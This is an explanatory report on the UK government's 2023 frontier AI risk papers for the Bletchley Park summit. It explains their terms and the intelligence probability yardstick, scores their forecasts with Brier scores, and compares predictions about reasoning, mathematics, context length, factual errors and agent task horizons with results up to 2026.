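# The UK government's 2023 frontier AI risk papers and how their forecasts fared

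## The October 2023 papers and the terms they use

In the last week of October 2023, the British government published three papers on the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems of the day, what such systems might be able to do next, and what harm they might cause. It wrote them for the AI Safety Summit, which it hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. This was the first global summit on AI safety held by a government. According to the UK government's press release announcing the papers, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* (2023), one of the summit's main objectives was a shared understanding of the risks, and the papers were to give the delegates something to discuss.

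The papers contain many statements about the future. Some fell due in 2025, some run to 2030, and many have no date.

### Who wrote what, and on what basis

The UK government's *Frontier AI* (2023), the web page that holds the documents, is dated 25 October 2023. The press release has the same date at its foot, but its text gives the date as Thursday 26 October, the day the prime minister presented the papers. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) used them to explain why Britain would set up an AI Safety Institute. By then, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), a government team with £100 million in funding, was already building the capacity to test models for dangerous abilities.

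The main document is the UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which the press release lists as *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI*. DSIT wrote it to make the case for more research. The paper describes what models could do at the time and how they might improve, and groups the risks into societal harms, misuse and loss of control. It draws on published material, and its nearly 280 notes cite academic papers, company documents, surveys and news reports. Many of its statements about the future therefore describe what other people expected, often alongside the views of those who expected the opposite.

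Eight outside experts reviewed a draft. They included Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner; Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and critic of inflated claims about AI; and Paul Christiano, who researches how to keep AI systems in line with human intentions. The others were Sara Hooker, William Isaac, Irene Solaiman, Alexander Babuta and John McDermid. The landing page advertises the panel. According to the discussion paper's acknowledgements, however, the panel "only provided comments for consideration" and the text does not represent its members' views, so the paper's forecasts cannot fairly be attributed to them.

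The Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which supports the UK government's chief scientific adviser, wrote Annex A, *Future risks of frontier AI* (2023). Officials consulted more than 50 experts between April and September 2023 and added desk research. Contributors included the machine learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the philosopher Shannon Vallor, and officials from the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and the National Cyber Security Centre. Seven contributors came from Google DeepMind, including its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and one each came from OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies building the models therefore had considerable influence on the evidence about how the models would develop, though their staff were also best placed to know. GO-Science in effect thanked its experts for tolerating "often unreasonable" deadlines, and it acknowledged that many of its references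 were preprints that had not yet been peer reviewed. The paper also briefly sets out five scenarios for AI in 2030.

Annex B, *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025*, is much shorter and has no named author. GO-Science's reference list credits it to "HMG", His Majesty's Government. It draws on new and existing research, intelligence assessments, expert insight and open sources. Sunak called it "an assessment by the UK intelligence communities", which overstated the role of intelligence, one of several kinds of source. The paper has no footnotes, so outsiders can't tell which judgements came from intelligence and which from other sources.

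The assessment is nonetheless the easiest of the three to check. Its unnamed drafters found the subject hard to assess, so they kept to the key risks, left out military uses and stopped at 2025. One passage covers only "the next 18 months", which would end in April 2025. The drafters also used terms from the probability yardstick in many of their judgements. The yardstick is a British intelligence scale that ties words such as "unlikely" to percentage ranges. GO-Science printed the same scale at the back of its paper.

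The papers were not government policy. The landing page carries a disclaimer for the discussion paper, and GO-Science put its own at the head of Annex A. The disclaimers are slightly at odds with the press release, in which Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, announced that Britain had become the first country to "formally summarise" the risks of the technology. Ministers wanted credit for the summary without committing to its contents. That is a reasonable position for a paper meant to start a debate among governments, but it means no department ever adopted these forecasts as a basis for its plans.

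### The stamp of April 2025

The discussion paper and the security assessment now both have "Updated 28 April 2025" at the top. If officials revised the forecasts in that update, they would have had eighteen months of results to draw on, which would make the forecasts hard to score fairly.

The change log on the landing page contains a more ordinary explanation. Its only entry after first publication is for the addition of Annex C, the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* (2024), which is the long version of the five scenarios. GO-Science had promised it "shortly" in October 2023 and put January 2024 on its cover, but then left it unpublished for more than a year. The chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, confirmed this order of events in the foreword to GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a new set of scenarios from June 2026. She wrote that GO-Science developed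 the first set in 2023 and published it in April 2025.

The forecasts in the discussion paper and its first two annexes date from October 2023. The scenarios do too in substance, although GO-Science had until January 2024 to work on the longer text. By then its count of experts had risen from over 50 to over 70. The full scenarios report still listed among its limitations that experts had developed and reviewed the scenarios "swiftly" to be ready for the summit, and that parts of them might soon become dated.

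### Frontier AI and its neighbours

All the papers define frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. The models that fit this definition change over time, so a forecast about frontier AI in 2025 is about the leading models of that year, which may not include the leading models of 2023.

In October 2023 the term "frontier AI" mainly covered the large language models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard. It excluded powerful but narrow systems. DSIT's examples of these were AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and the image generator DALL·E 3. The summit's scope was slightly wider than the discussion paper's because it also included narrow systems with dangerous abilities, such as models for bioengineering.

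Two other labels overlap with this one. A foundation model is one that developers train on very large amounts of data and can then adapt to many tasks. Generative AI means any system that creates new content, whether text, images, sound or video. GO-Science thought that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model, arguably met all of these definitions, which is why people used the terms interchangeably. But not every system meets all of them. The security assessment is about generative AI, so its subject includes a cheap voice-cloning tool used by a fraudster. On a strict reading, the same tool falls outside the scope of the discussion paper, though DSIT discussed voice impersonation there anyway.

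### How developers make a language model

A large language model (LLM) is a machine-learning model that can recognise, summarise and produce text. Developers build one in two phases.

The first is pre-training. The developer runs millions or billions of documents through the model, which learns to predict each next word (strictly, each next token, a short run of characters). Its predictions are random at first. Each error leads to small changes in the model's parameters, or weights, the hundreds of billions of numbers that determine its output, and the predictions gradually improve. By the end, the model is significantly better than a person at guessing the next word of a randomly chosen document. Most of its core abilities come from this phase, including many that nobody set out to teach it.

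After pre-training, the developer fine-tunes the model by training it further on a carefully chosen set of data, to make it better at a specialised task or to make it behave as the developer would like. Fine-tuning costs a tiny fraction of what pre-training costs, so people with little money can change a powerful model a good deal once they have a copy of it. They can also use fine-tuning to remove any safety training the developer put in.

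"Compute" means computing power. DSIT used the word both for the hardware, chiefly specialised chips, and for the number of operations a developer runs on it to train a model. The vast majority of this compute goes into pre-training. The parameters do not change after release, so the model does not learn from its conversations. Any "memory" it seems to have comes from its training data or from text the user has supplied.

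### Agents, open weights and AGI

An AI agent takes a sequence of actions towards a goal with little or no human involvement, whereas a language model on its own only answers a request with text. In 2023 developers made agents by adding a scaffold, an ordinary computer program, to a language model. The scaffold prompts the model to break a goal into smaller tasks, passes those tasks to further copies of the model, stores useful information, and connects the model to tools such as a web browser. A better scaffold can give an old model new abilities without changing the model itself, which was one of DSIT's reasons for thinking that tests before release might understate what a model could do.

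Some developers keep a model on their own computers and let others use it through an interface, known as an API, which allows them to monitor use and withdraw access. Others publish the model's parameters, or weights, for anyone to download. The 2023 papers call these models "open-source", but "open-weight" is more exact, and GO-Science had switched to that term by June 2026. Once the weights are published, anyone can copy the model, fine-tune it and run it in private, for research or for crime, and the developer cannot recall it. An openly released model can also be trained on the outputs of a closed one. DSIT cited Alpaca, which was trained on answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 but lacked its safety features.

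The last term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), is the hardest to define. The GO-Science paper's glossary describes it as a machine-driven capability to reach human-level or higher performance across most cognitive tasks, a category that includes memory, planning, reasoning and learning. DSIT preferred to write about "advanced general-purpose AI agents", highly autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable tasks better than human experts. This definition sets a higher standard, since GO-Science required only human-level performance. It also covers a different range of tasks, since plenty of valuable work is not purely cognitive. GO-Science expected people to dispute whether any future system had reached AGI, and organised its paper around specific capabilities instead.

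### The models of October 2023

Most of the papers' examples came from GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. It accepted images as well as text, took prompts of up to about 24,000 words, and was trained on data up to September 2021. Its uneven results puzzled people. At launch it ranked in the top 11% on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American university entrance test, but in the bottom 20% on the AMC 10, a harder school competition. It identified a death cap mushroom from a photograph but misidentified the chemical structure of xylazine as thiamine (vitamin B1).

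Anthropic's Claude accepted much longer prompts, up to about 75,000 words, but the GO-Science paper cites evidence that models did worse on very long prompts, especially when the important information was in the middle. Claude 2, then the current version, and Google's PaLM 2 both scored above 85% on a standard set of primary-school mathematics problems. Meta's Llama 2 was the prominent open-weight model. GO-Science singled out Meta as a company that gave its models away even though it had the resources to compete with the leading laboratories.

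All of these models produced false statements in a confident tone, which the field calls hallucination. They could pass professional examinations but fail at simple problems. Some experts explained this as the beginnings of general reasoning, and others as a combination of memorised text and rules of thumb. The models gave apt answers to questions that no training text contained, which supported the first view, but in some experiments they did worse when researchers reworded a familiar question, which supported the second. Half of British adults told the Office for National Statistics that they did not use AI at all, and 5% said they used it a lot, though it is unclear what they counted as AI.

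Agents were at an even earlier stage. The best known was AutoGPT, a scaffold that ran on GPT-4. According to an unverified blog post, it built an app from start to finish, but other users found that it kept getting stuck in a loop of its own questions and answers. In more careful tests, ARC Evals, the research group that later became METR, tried out four agents that ran on GPT-4 and Claude. The agents were inconsistent at listing the top ten articles on the BBC news site, and they failed to work out which employees had recently joined a company. Agents did better in confined settings, such as the video game Minecraft, and one helped with a chemical synthesis by searching the web and writing code for laboratory robots. Overall, DSIT judged that the agents of late 2023 struggled with most tasks.

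## Probability words and how to score them

Many forecasts in the two annexes use terms from the probability yardstick. The ranges below come from the security assessment, and the midpoints are calculated from them.

| Term | Range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% | 2.5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | 15% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | 30% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | 45% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% | 65% |
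| Highly likely | 80–90% | 85% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% | 97.5% |

Two of the terms can mislead a newcomer. "Realistic possibility" means a probability just under 50%, though it sounds as if it means only that something could happen. "Unlikely" still means a chance of roughly one in three.

### Where the scale came from

Sherman Kent, who directed intelligence analysis at the CIA, proposed a seven-step scale of this kind in 1964. No agency adopted it at the time, according to Dhami's *Towards an Evidence-Based Approach to Communicating Uncertainty in Intelligence Analysis* (2018). She dates the first official scales in Britain and the United States to the mid-2000s and explains them partly as a response to the invasion of Iraq, which followed misleading intelligence about weapons of mass destruction. The UK government's news story *Defence Intelligence* (2023) dates the British scale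 to the early 2000s. If that date is right, the scale may have come before the invasion.

The first British scale gave some of the words quite different meanings. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) compared it with its American counterpart and found that the two differed on every phrase. "Unlikely" meant 15–20% on the British scale and 20–45% on the American one. The 2023 yardstick puts it at 25–35%, so a reader who learned the word from older British reports would have taken the 2023 forecasts as more confident than they were.

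The bands cover only 70 of the 100 percentage points, with six five-point gaps between them, so the yardstick has no word for 22% or 52%. The official reason for the gaps, given in the Defence Intelligence story, is that a continuous scale would create a false impression of accuracy. Dhami objected to the gaps in the older scale because an analyst whose estimate fell into one had to distort it to fit a neighbouring band. This objection is weaker now because the gaps are small and the current guidance, the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), marks most of the limits as approximate.

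According to the same guidance, analysts use words because most intelligence judgements do not come from quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look more precise than it is. Canadian analysts gave another reason in a study that Dhami cites: they worried that managers would use numbers to evaluate their performance, since numbers are so easy to test. Outsiders have good reason to convert the words back into numbers because that makes the forecasts easier to test.

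### How readers understand the words

In 1961 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that a CIA plan to topple the Cuban government had a "fair chance" of success. *Vague verbiage in forecasting*, an article from the forecasting company Good Judgment, describes a workshop whose participants gave that phrase probabilities ranging from 15% to 75%.

An agreed scale only partly solves this problem, even among professionals. Ho and colleagues asked 27 British intelligence analysts how well each of eleven probabilities, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, matched a given term. On average, the best match for "unlikely" was 28%, for "highly unlikely" 18% and for "likely" 74%, all of which fall inside today's official bands. The analysts' answers matched the bands less well at the ends of the scale. Their average for "almost certainly" was 89%, well below the official 95–100%, and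 for "remote chance" it was 17%, more than three times the official maximum. Individual analysts also differed widely. In a later study, *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025) gave the yardstick's seven terms to 62 Dutch analysts and officer cadets, who did not fully keep to the official meanings either.

Members of the public have less practice. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people sentences from American intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers had in mind. They measured how far each reader's range overlapped with the official American one. With no guide, the average overlap was 32%. A link to a table of the official meanings raised it only to 39%, because more than half of the readers never opened the table. Putting the official range in brackets beside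 the word raised the overlap to 66%. Of the four terms tested, readers had the most trouble with "unlikely".

The British annexes put their yardstick in a figure at the back, an arrangement closest to the linked table, so most readers in 2023 probably relied on their own sense of the words. Averaged over many people, that sense was not far off. The readers' mean best estimate for "unlikely" was 29%, and the British midpoint is 30%. For the extreme terms, though, the errors run toward the middle of the scale. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, prepared for the European Food Safety Authority, reviews studies in which readers underestimated high probabilities and overestimated low ones. A minister who read "almost certain" may have understood something closer to "very likely".

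### Three kinds of statement

The 2023 papers make three kinds of statements about the future. The yardstick applies to only some of these statements, and only graded judgements can be scored.

A graded judgement pairs an event with a term from the yardstick. One example, which also includes a date, is "We assess that generative AI is unlikely to fully automate computer hacking by 2025". Leaving out repeats, the security assessment contains about twenty such judgements. Some similar sentences give no probability. The assessment describes generative AI as "more likely to amplify existing risks than create new ones", which compares two outcomes without stating how probable either is. It also uses a plain "will" in places, as in the claim that private companies will remain key actors in frontier research. Events can prove such claims right or wrong, but the wording gives no level of confidence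 to score.

The GO-Science paper uses yardstick terms for its own judgements, but it also reports that many experts considered an existential threat from AI "highly unlikely". Those experts may never have seen the yardstick, so it would be wrong to assume they meant 10–20%.

The second kind consists of sentences with "may", "could" or "has the potential to". The security assessment has many of these, including the warning that by 2026 synthetic media "could comprise a large proportion of online content". That sentence is true whether such media fill half the internet in 2026 or remain rare, because "could" is compatible with any probability above zero. British intelligence guidance now discourages this wording. The UK government gives "if X were to occur then Y might happen" as an example of language that implies a judgement without making clear what it is. Such warnings can still be useful,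 because they can help officials decide which dangers to watch for. It's reasonable to give the paper some credit if the danger arrived, but not much, because the warning could not have turned out to be wrong.

Scenarios are the third kind. GO-Science stated that its five accounts of 2030 "are not predictions". It designed them to test policies, so it left out new government interventions and any future that was largely benign. The five therefore do not represent the full range of what GO-Science thought might happen, and none has a probability. Events can resemble one scenario more than another, but that does not make the scenario a successful forecast.

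### The dispute over quantitative forecasting

GO-Science had doubts about putting numbers on the future of AI, and called quantitative forecasting "a limited tool" in paragraph 20 of its paper. Such forecasts rest on assumptions about the future, may miss relevant factors, and may draw on too narrow a pool of expertise. Forecasts of technology often turn out too high or too low, and GO-Science thought they worked better when combined with qualitative insight.

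The paper gave three examples of what a numerical forecast of AI might leave out: what developers could achieve by combining several AI systems, the effect of laws and organisational culture, and how willing the public would be to adopt the technology. It also criticised surveys of experts about AI, which had been run since the early 1970s, because their questions and definitions varied too much to compare easily and some had small or unrepresentative samples. It acknowledged that the steady gains from larger models gave "some basis" for prediction. New abilities were harder to predict, because many experts believed they could appear without warning as models grew.

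*On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* describes an experiment in which 1,202 people read a hypothetical intelligence assessment. Those who saw numerical ranges, with or without words beside them, understood the intended probabilities significantly better than those who saw words alone. Wintle and colleagues report that a Canadian intelligence unit put numbers next to its probability words between 2004 and 2011, in the form "very unlikely (1/10)". Staff resisted at first but grew used to it, and the head of the project reported that they paid closer attention to their judgements. Wintle and colleagues also cite evidence that people who forecast similar events can reliably distinguish nine to twelve levels of probability. If so, a scale of seven words loses some information.

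None of this shows that numerical forecasts of AI are accurate, which was GO-Science's main concern. Its criticism is fair for a trend line extended without considering regulation or public attitudes, but much weaker for an expert's estimate of "80%" that takes them into account. GO-Science made much the same kind of estimate when it wrote "highly likely" and printed a scale on which those words mean 80–90%. The same factors could make either forecast wrong, but the mistake is easier to find afterwards if the forecast is a number.

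### The Brier score

The usual way to find it is the Brier score. Take the probability the forecaster stated, *p*, and the outcome, *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score is the square of the difference:

(*p* − *o*)²

A perfect forecast scores 0, and total confidence in the wrong answer scores 1. The score for a set of forecasts is the average of their individual scores. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25, so 0.25 is a natural baseline for a forecaster with no knowledge.

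Because the score squares the error, forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they believe, without exaggerating or hedging. If the true probability of an event is *q*, a forecaster who states *p* can expect an average score of (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The forecaster cannot change the second term, and the first is smallest when *p* equals *q*.

Four judgements from the security assessment illustrate the scoring calculation, which uses the midpoint of each band as the stated probability. The first three outcomes are fairly clear. The fourth depends on what counts as fully automated hacking, so it has two scores, one for each possible outcome.

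| Judgement | Term | Probability | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers release larger language models | Almost certain | 0.975 | Happened | 0.0006 |
| The pace of development slows | Unlikely | 0.30 | Did not happen | 0.09 |
| Open models overtake the leading commercial ones | Highly unlikely | 0.15 | Did not happen | 0.0225 |
| Generative AI fully automates hacking | Unlikely | 0.30 | Did not happen, or happened | 0.09 or 0.49 |

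The average is 0.051 if nobody fully automated hacking in time and 0.151 if somebody did. Both beat 0.25.

Midpoints are a convention, and the drafters may have had other numbers in mind. The choice makes little difference here, and the exact value of "unlikely" matters far less than the verdict on hacking. If each probability could lie anywhere in its band, the average would fall between 0.034 and 0.072 in the first case and between 0.124 and 0.182 in the second. Using the meanings British analysts gave the words in the study by Ho and colleagues, the two averages are 0.052 and 0.160.

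A single result also proves little about a drafter's skill. Suppose he uses "unlikely" to mean a 30% chance, and exactly 30% of the events he calls "unlikely" happen. His probabilities are right, but he still scores 0.49 on the events that happen and 0.09 on the rest, for an average of 0.21.

### What "by 2025" means

Scoring a forecast requires a clear deadline, and the security assessment uses two different deadlines. Most of its dated judgements run "to 2025" or "by 2025", but paragraph 8 covers only "the next 18 months", to April 2025.

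*Safety and Security Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence to 2025* seems to treat "by 2025" and "over the next 18 months" as the same deadline. Its summary says that generative AI was more likely to amplify existing risks than to create wholly new ones "by 2025", and paragraph 8 has almost the same sentence with "over the next 18 months" in place of the date. That suggests a deadline of roughly April 2025 throughout. However, an ordinary reader could fairly expect a forecast "to 2025" to hold until the end of that year. "By 2025" could also mean before the year begins, but that would allow only 14 months and fits badly with paragraph 8.

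It is fairest to check each judgement at an early cut-off, the end of April 2025, and a late one, 31 December 2025, and to give both verdicts where they differ. The late cut-off allows eight more months both for the things the drafters expected and for the things they called unlikely, so it does not consistently favour the drafters. Evidence from 2026 comes too late to change a score, but it can show whether a forecast was wrong by months or by years.

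### Why safe predictions flatter a score

Easy questions improve the average score. In October 2023 hardly anyone would have bet against the release of larger language models. GO-Science reported that the leading laboratories were expected to use about ten times as much computing power for their next models. The forecast that larger models would be released was correct but took no special insight, and its near-perfect score of 0.0006 lowers the average. The other three judgements average 0.068 or 0.201, compared with 0.051 or 0.151 for all four.

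In the worse case, in which the hacking forecast failed, a drafter could cut the average from 0.151 to 0.061 by adding six more "almost certain" judgements that all come true. The drafter would have learned nothing, and the one serious mistake would still be there. The security assessment comes close to this. More than a third of its graded judgements are "almost certain", and several are very hard to get wrong, such as that open models will improve and that there will be risks nobody anticipated. The second could be wrong only if the drafters had anticipated every risk.

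The easy judgements are also not independent of one another. Larger models, better open models and more competition between developers all follow from continued investment in AI, so a drafter who was right about the investment would get credit for it several times. Comparing scores with 0.25, the score for answering 50% to everything, can't correct for any of this, because nobody who followed the field in 2023 thought the chance of larger models being released was only 50%. It is better to compare the forecasts with what a well-informed person would have said at the time. By that standard, the forecast about larger models counts for almost nothing, while those on hacking and open models count for much more because informed people could disagree about them.

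## What models would be able to do

The prediction that models would improve was among the safest in the 2023 papers. GO-Science thought it "almost certain" that frontier models would become more capable over the next few years, provided that developers could still get the data, compute, money and skills they needed. Both this forecast and the security assessment's forecast of larger language models came true well before April 2025.

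Neither judgement specified which abilities would improve, and GO-Science admitted that this was unclear. It did say that, to become more generally capable, the models of 2023 needed better memory, planning, reasoning and accuracy, more autonomy, a better understanding of the physical world, and some ability to improve themselves after release. GO-Science also reported that some experts expected models to solve harder mathematics, write longer structured texts, analyse data and handle more kinds of media. These expectations have no dates or probabilities, so they can be compared with the models of late 2025 but not scored.

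### Reasoning, planning and mathematics

Models in 2023 were better at listing the broad steps of a plan than at working out the details. They also planned worse when researchers gave the key variables random names, which GO-Science took as a possible sign of pattern-matching.

The same passage contains one of the paper's few dated forecasts, that developers were expected to release systems with better planning and memory "before 2024", which was then about ten weeks away. The forecast was right about memory if longer prompts count, since OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, announced in November 2023, accepted about four times as much text as the longest version of GPT-4. The clearest advance in planning came later, in September 2024, when OpenAI released an early version of o1, the first prominent reasoning model. Reasoning models write out a long series of intermediate steps before answering.

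*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested o1 on the weakness GO-Science had described. The model had to plan how to rearrange stacks of blocks. It solved 98% of the ordinary puzzles and 53% when the researchers disguised the same puzzles with unrelated words. No earlier language model had reached 5% on the disguised version. The gap suggests that o1 still relied partly on familiar wording, though much less than its predecessors.

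Progress in mathematics was easier to see. GPT-4 had ranked in the bottom 20% on the AMC 10, a contest for American students. Those who do well on it go on to the AIME, a harder contest with 15 problems. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o, its main model before o1, solved 12% of the 2024 AIME problems on average, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each.

In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that an experimental model had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Each model solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 points out of 42, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit. Olympiad coordinators marked Google DeepMind's answers, while OpenAI hired former medallists to mark its own. Neither model was publicly available. When the academic project MathArena gave the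 same problems to publicly available models, the best scored about 31%, too low for a bronze medal.

The experts who expected "more complex mathematics" were right, but they would also have been right if models had improved far less. The 2023 papers gave readers no reason to expect a model to go from the bottom fifth of a school competition to an Olympiad gold medal in just over two years.

### The assumption about pre-training

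The discussion paper described a way of building models that was about to change. DSIT wrote that developers spent the vast majority of their compute on pre-training, "when most core capabilities are learnt". This was a fair description of GPT-4. It also shaped DSIT's expectations, since its main evidence for continued progress was that models predict the next word more accurately as developers add compute and data. On this view, better reasoning would come mostly from larger pre-training runs.

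Reasoning models get much of their ability from a form of reinforcement learning that comes after pre-training. The developer gives the model a large set of problems and has it try each one many times. A program checks the final answers, and training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the text that led to correct answers more likely. Nobody has to write out worked solutions, but there must be a reliable way to check the answers, so the method works best in mathematics and programming.

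The Chinese company DeepSeek published a clear test of the method in January 2025. It trained an already pre-trained model with reinforcement learning alone, rewarding correct answers and a set format. The model's average score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 71%. Pre-training cannot explain the gain, because it was complete before the first score was measured. The model's answers also became much longer during training, although DeepSeek had not rewarded length.

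Models also changed in how much computing they do after a user asks a question. OpenAI found that o1's accuracy rose both with more reinforcement learning and with more time to work on each problem. A developer could now improve an answer by using more computing to produce it, without making the model larger. In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which it described as its largest model for chat. By OpenAI's own figures, GPT-4.5 solved 37% of the 2024 AIME problems, while o3-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI sold as small and cheap, solved 87%. The security assessment's forecast of "higher performing, larger" models treated size and performance as rising together, which was no longer true in mathematics.

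DSIT was arguably still right about where core capabilities come from. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt at a problem, but with hundreds of attempts the original models solved at least as many problems, and often more. Reinforcement learning may therefore mainly teach a model to find quickly the solutions it could already find occasionally. This matters for understanding how models learn, but less for forecasting what they can do, because most users need the first answer to be right.

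DSIT's claim about compute also held for a while, since the first reasoning models needed little compute for reinforcement learning compared with pre-training. The claim was less accurate by July 2025, when xAI reported using about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training in Grok 4.

The papers did mention most of the techniques behind later progress. DSIT noted that asking a model to think "step by step" significantly improved its answers to mathematics and logic problems, and reasoning models are trained to work this way without being asked. It listed improvements made after pre-training as a source of recent progress. It also saw promise in training models to act as agents that browse the internet and carry out long sequences of actions. GO-Science pointed to new training methods for planning and to the use of AI feedback during reinforcement learning.

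DSIT treated improvements made after pre-training as additions that helped in specific domains and were cheap enough for many people to afford. It did not consider that the leading companies might spend heavily on such improvements, or that they might produce the largest gains in reasoning.

### Memory, factual errors and media

Maximum prompt length grew faster than anything else on GO-Science's list. In October 2023 Claude had the highest limit, at about 75,000 words. Google announced a model in February 2024 that could take about 700,000, and by the end of 2025 several developers offered models with similar limits. GO-Science had warned that the cost of running a model rose with the square of the prompt's length, which would have made prompts this long very expensive without more efficient methods.

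Its other warning, about accuracy, was still valid. *Context Rot* (2025), a study by the software company Chroma, tested 18 models and found that they became less reliable as the prompt grew longer, even on simple tasks. The main commercial models still did not learn from their conversations. Chatbots' "memory" features store notes or search old conversations and add the results to the prompt, much like the retrieval systems that GO-Science described as a possible form of long-term memory.

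Factual errors were the most persistent problem. GO-Science doubted that developers could fully remove them with the designs then in use, because a language model produces likely sequences of words and has no built-in way to check facts. Later reasoning models still made such errors. On OpenAI's own test of questions about public figures, o3, released in April 2025, gave false answers 33% of the time, compared with 16% for the older o1. OpenAI attributed this to o3 making more claims overall, which led to more correct claims as well as more false ones.

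Both papers suggested connecting models to up-to-date sources as one remedy. Web search was a standard feature of chatbots by 2025, but it did not solve the problem either. In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, for which journalists in 18 countries checked about 3,000 answers to questions about the news. They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers and a major inaccuracy in 20%.

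Models came to handle more kinds of media, as forecast. In 2023 GPT-4 could accept images but produced only text, and video generators made short, silent and often distorted clips. In May 2025 Google released Veo 3, which produced realistic clips with matching speech and sound effects, although each lasted only a few seconds.

### Agents and the length of their tasks

The agents of 2023 tended to get stuck in loops, and GO-Science expected that making them useful for more than basic tasks would take substantial research. They needed better accuracy and planning, a working memory, and the ability to correct their own mistakes. Three sets of tests show how much they had improved by the end of 2025.

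The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, tested models on software tasks that experts thought would take a skilled person at least an hour. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models of late 2023 completed fewer than 5% of the tasks, and the best of mid-2025 completed more than 40%.

SWE-bench, which Jimenez and colleagues introduced in October 2023, uses real problems that people reported in 12 open-source Python projects. A model has to edit the project's code so that it passes a set of tests. The best model at the time, Claude 2, solved 2% of the 2,294 problems. In November 2025 Anthropic reported a score of about 81% for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that human reviewers had checked. The two scores aren't fully comparable, because the reviewers removed many unclear or unfair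 problems. The projects are also public, so models may have been trained on some of the solutions, a risk that GO-Science had raised about tests in general.

Part of the improvement on SWE-bench came from scaffolds, the programs that connect a model to its tools. AISI found that in late 2024 the best scaffold raised the success rate by almost 40% compared with a basic scaffold on the same generation of models. This supports DSIT's warning that testing a model on its own could understate its abilities. The gap had narrowed by AISI's latest tests, perhaps because models had become better at managing a task or because few of the benchmark's problems were still hard for them.

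The best-known measurement comes from METR, formerly ARC Evals. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, so a two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take such a person two hours, though the agent usually finishes them several times faster.

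METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The AI agents then try the same tasks several times each. METR fits a curve to each agent's results, in which the probability of success *p* falls as the human time *t* increases:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, because *p* is one half when *t* equals *h*. *β* determines how steeply success falls on longer tasks. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*), so an agent with a 50% horizon of four hours has an 80% horizon of one hour if *β* is 1 and 15 minutes if *β* is 0.5.

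In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* replaced the original 170 tasks with a revised set of 228 and gave new estimates for 14 models. The table shows five of these estimates, in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Released | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
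| o3 | April 2025 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

On the revised tasks, the leading models' horizon grew from less than four minutes to more than five hours. Kwa and colleagues attributed the improvement to greater reliability, better reasoning and tool use, and an ability to adapt to mistakes. GO-Science had said that agents needed similar abilities.

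### Corrections to the time horizons

The figures for the best models are less exact than they appear in the table. Of the 31 tasks that METR rated at eight hours or more, people had completed only five under timed conditions, and METR relied on estimates for the rest.

In March 2026, METR also corrected an error in its method. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the original calculation penalised steep curves. This made the curves too flat, which moved the 50% mark to a longer task for strong models. Removing the penalty reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20%. A cut of that size would take Claude Opus 4.5 from 320 minutes to 256, or just over four hours.

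Occasional failures on very easy tasks have a similar effect, because they also flatten the curve. METR showed this with Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026 with a horizon of 12 hours. When METR changed the data so that the model never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell to nine hours, even though the altered results were better than the real ones. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. The horizon also depends on which tasks are included. Without the minority of tasks that METR has made public, the model's horizon dropped to about seven hours.

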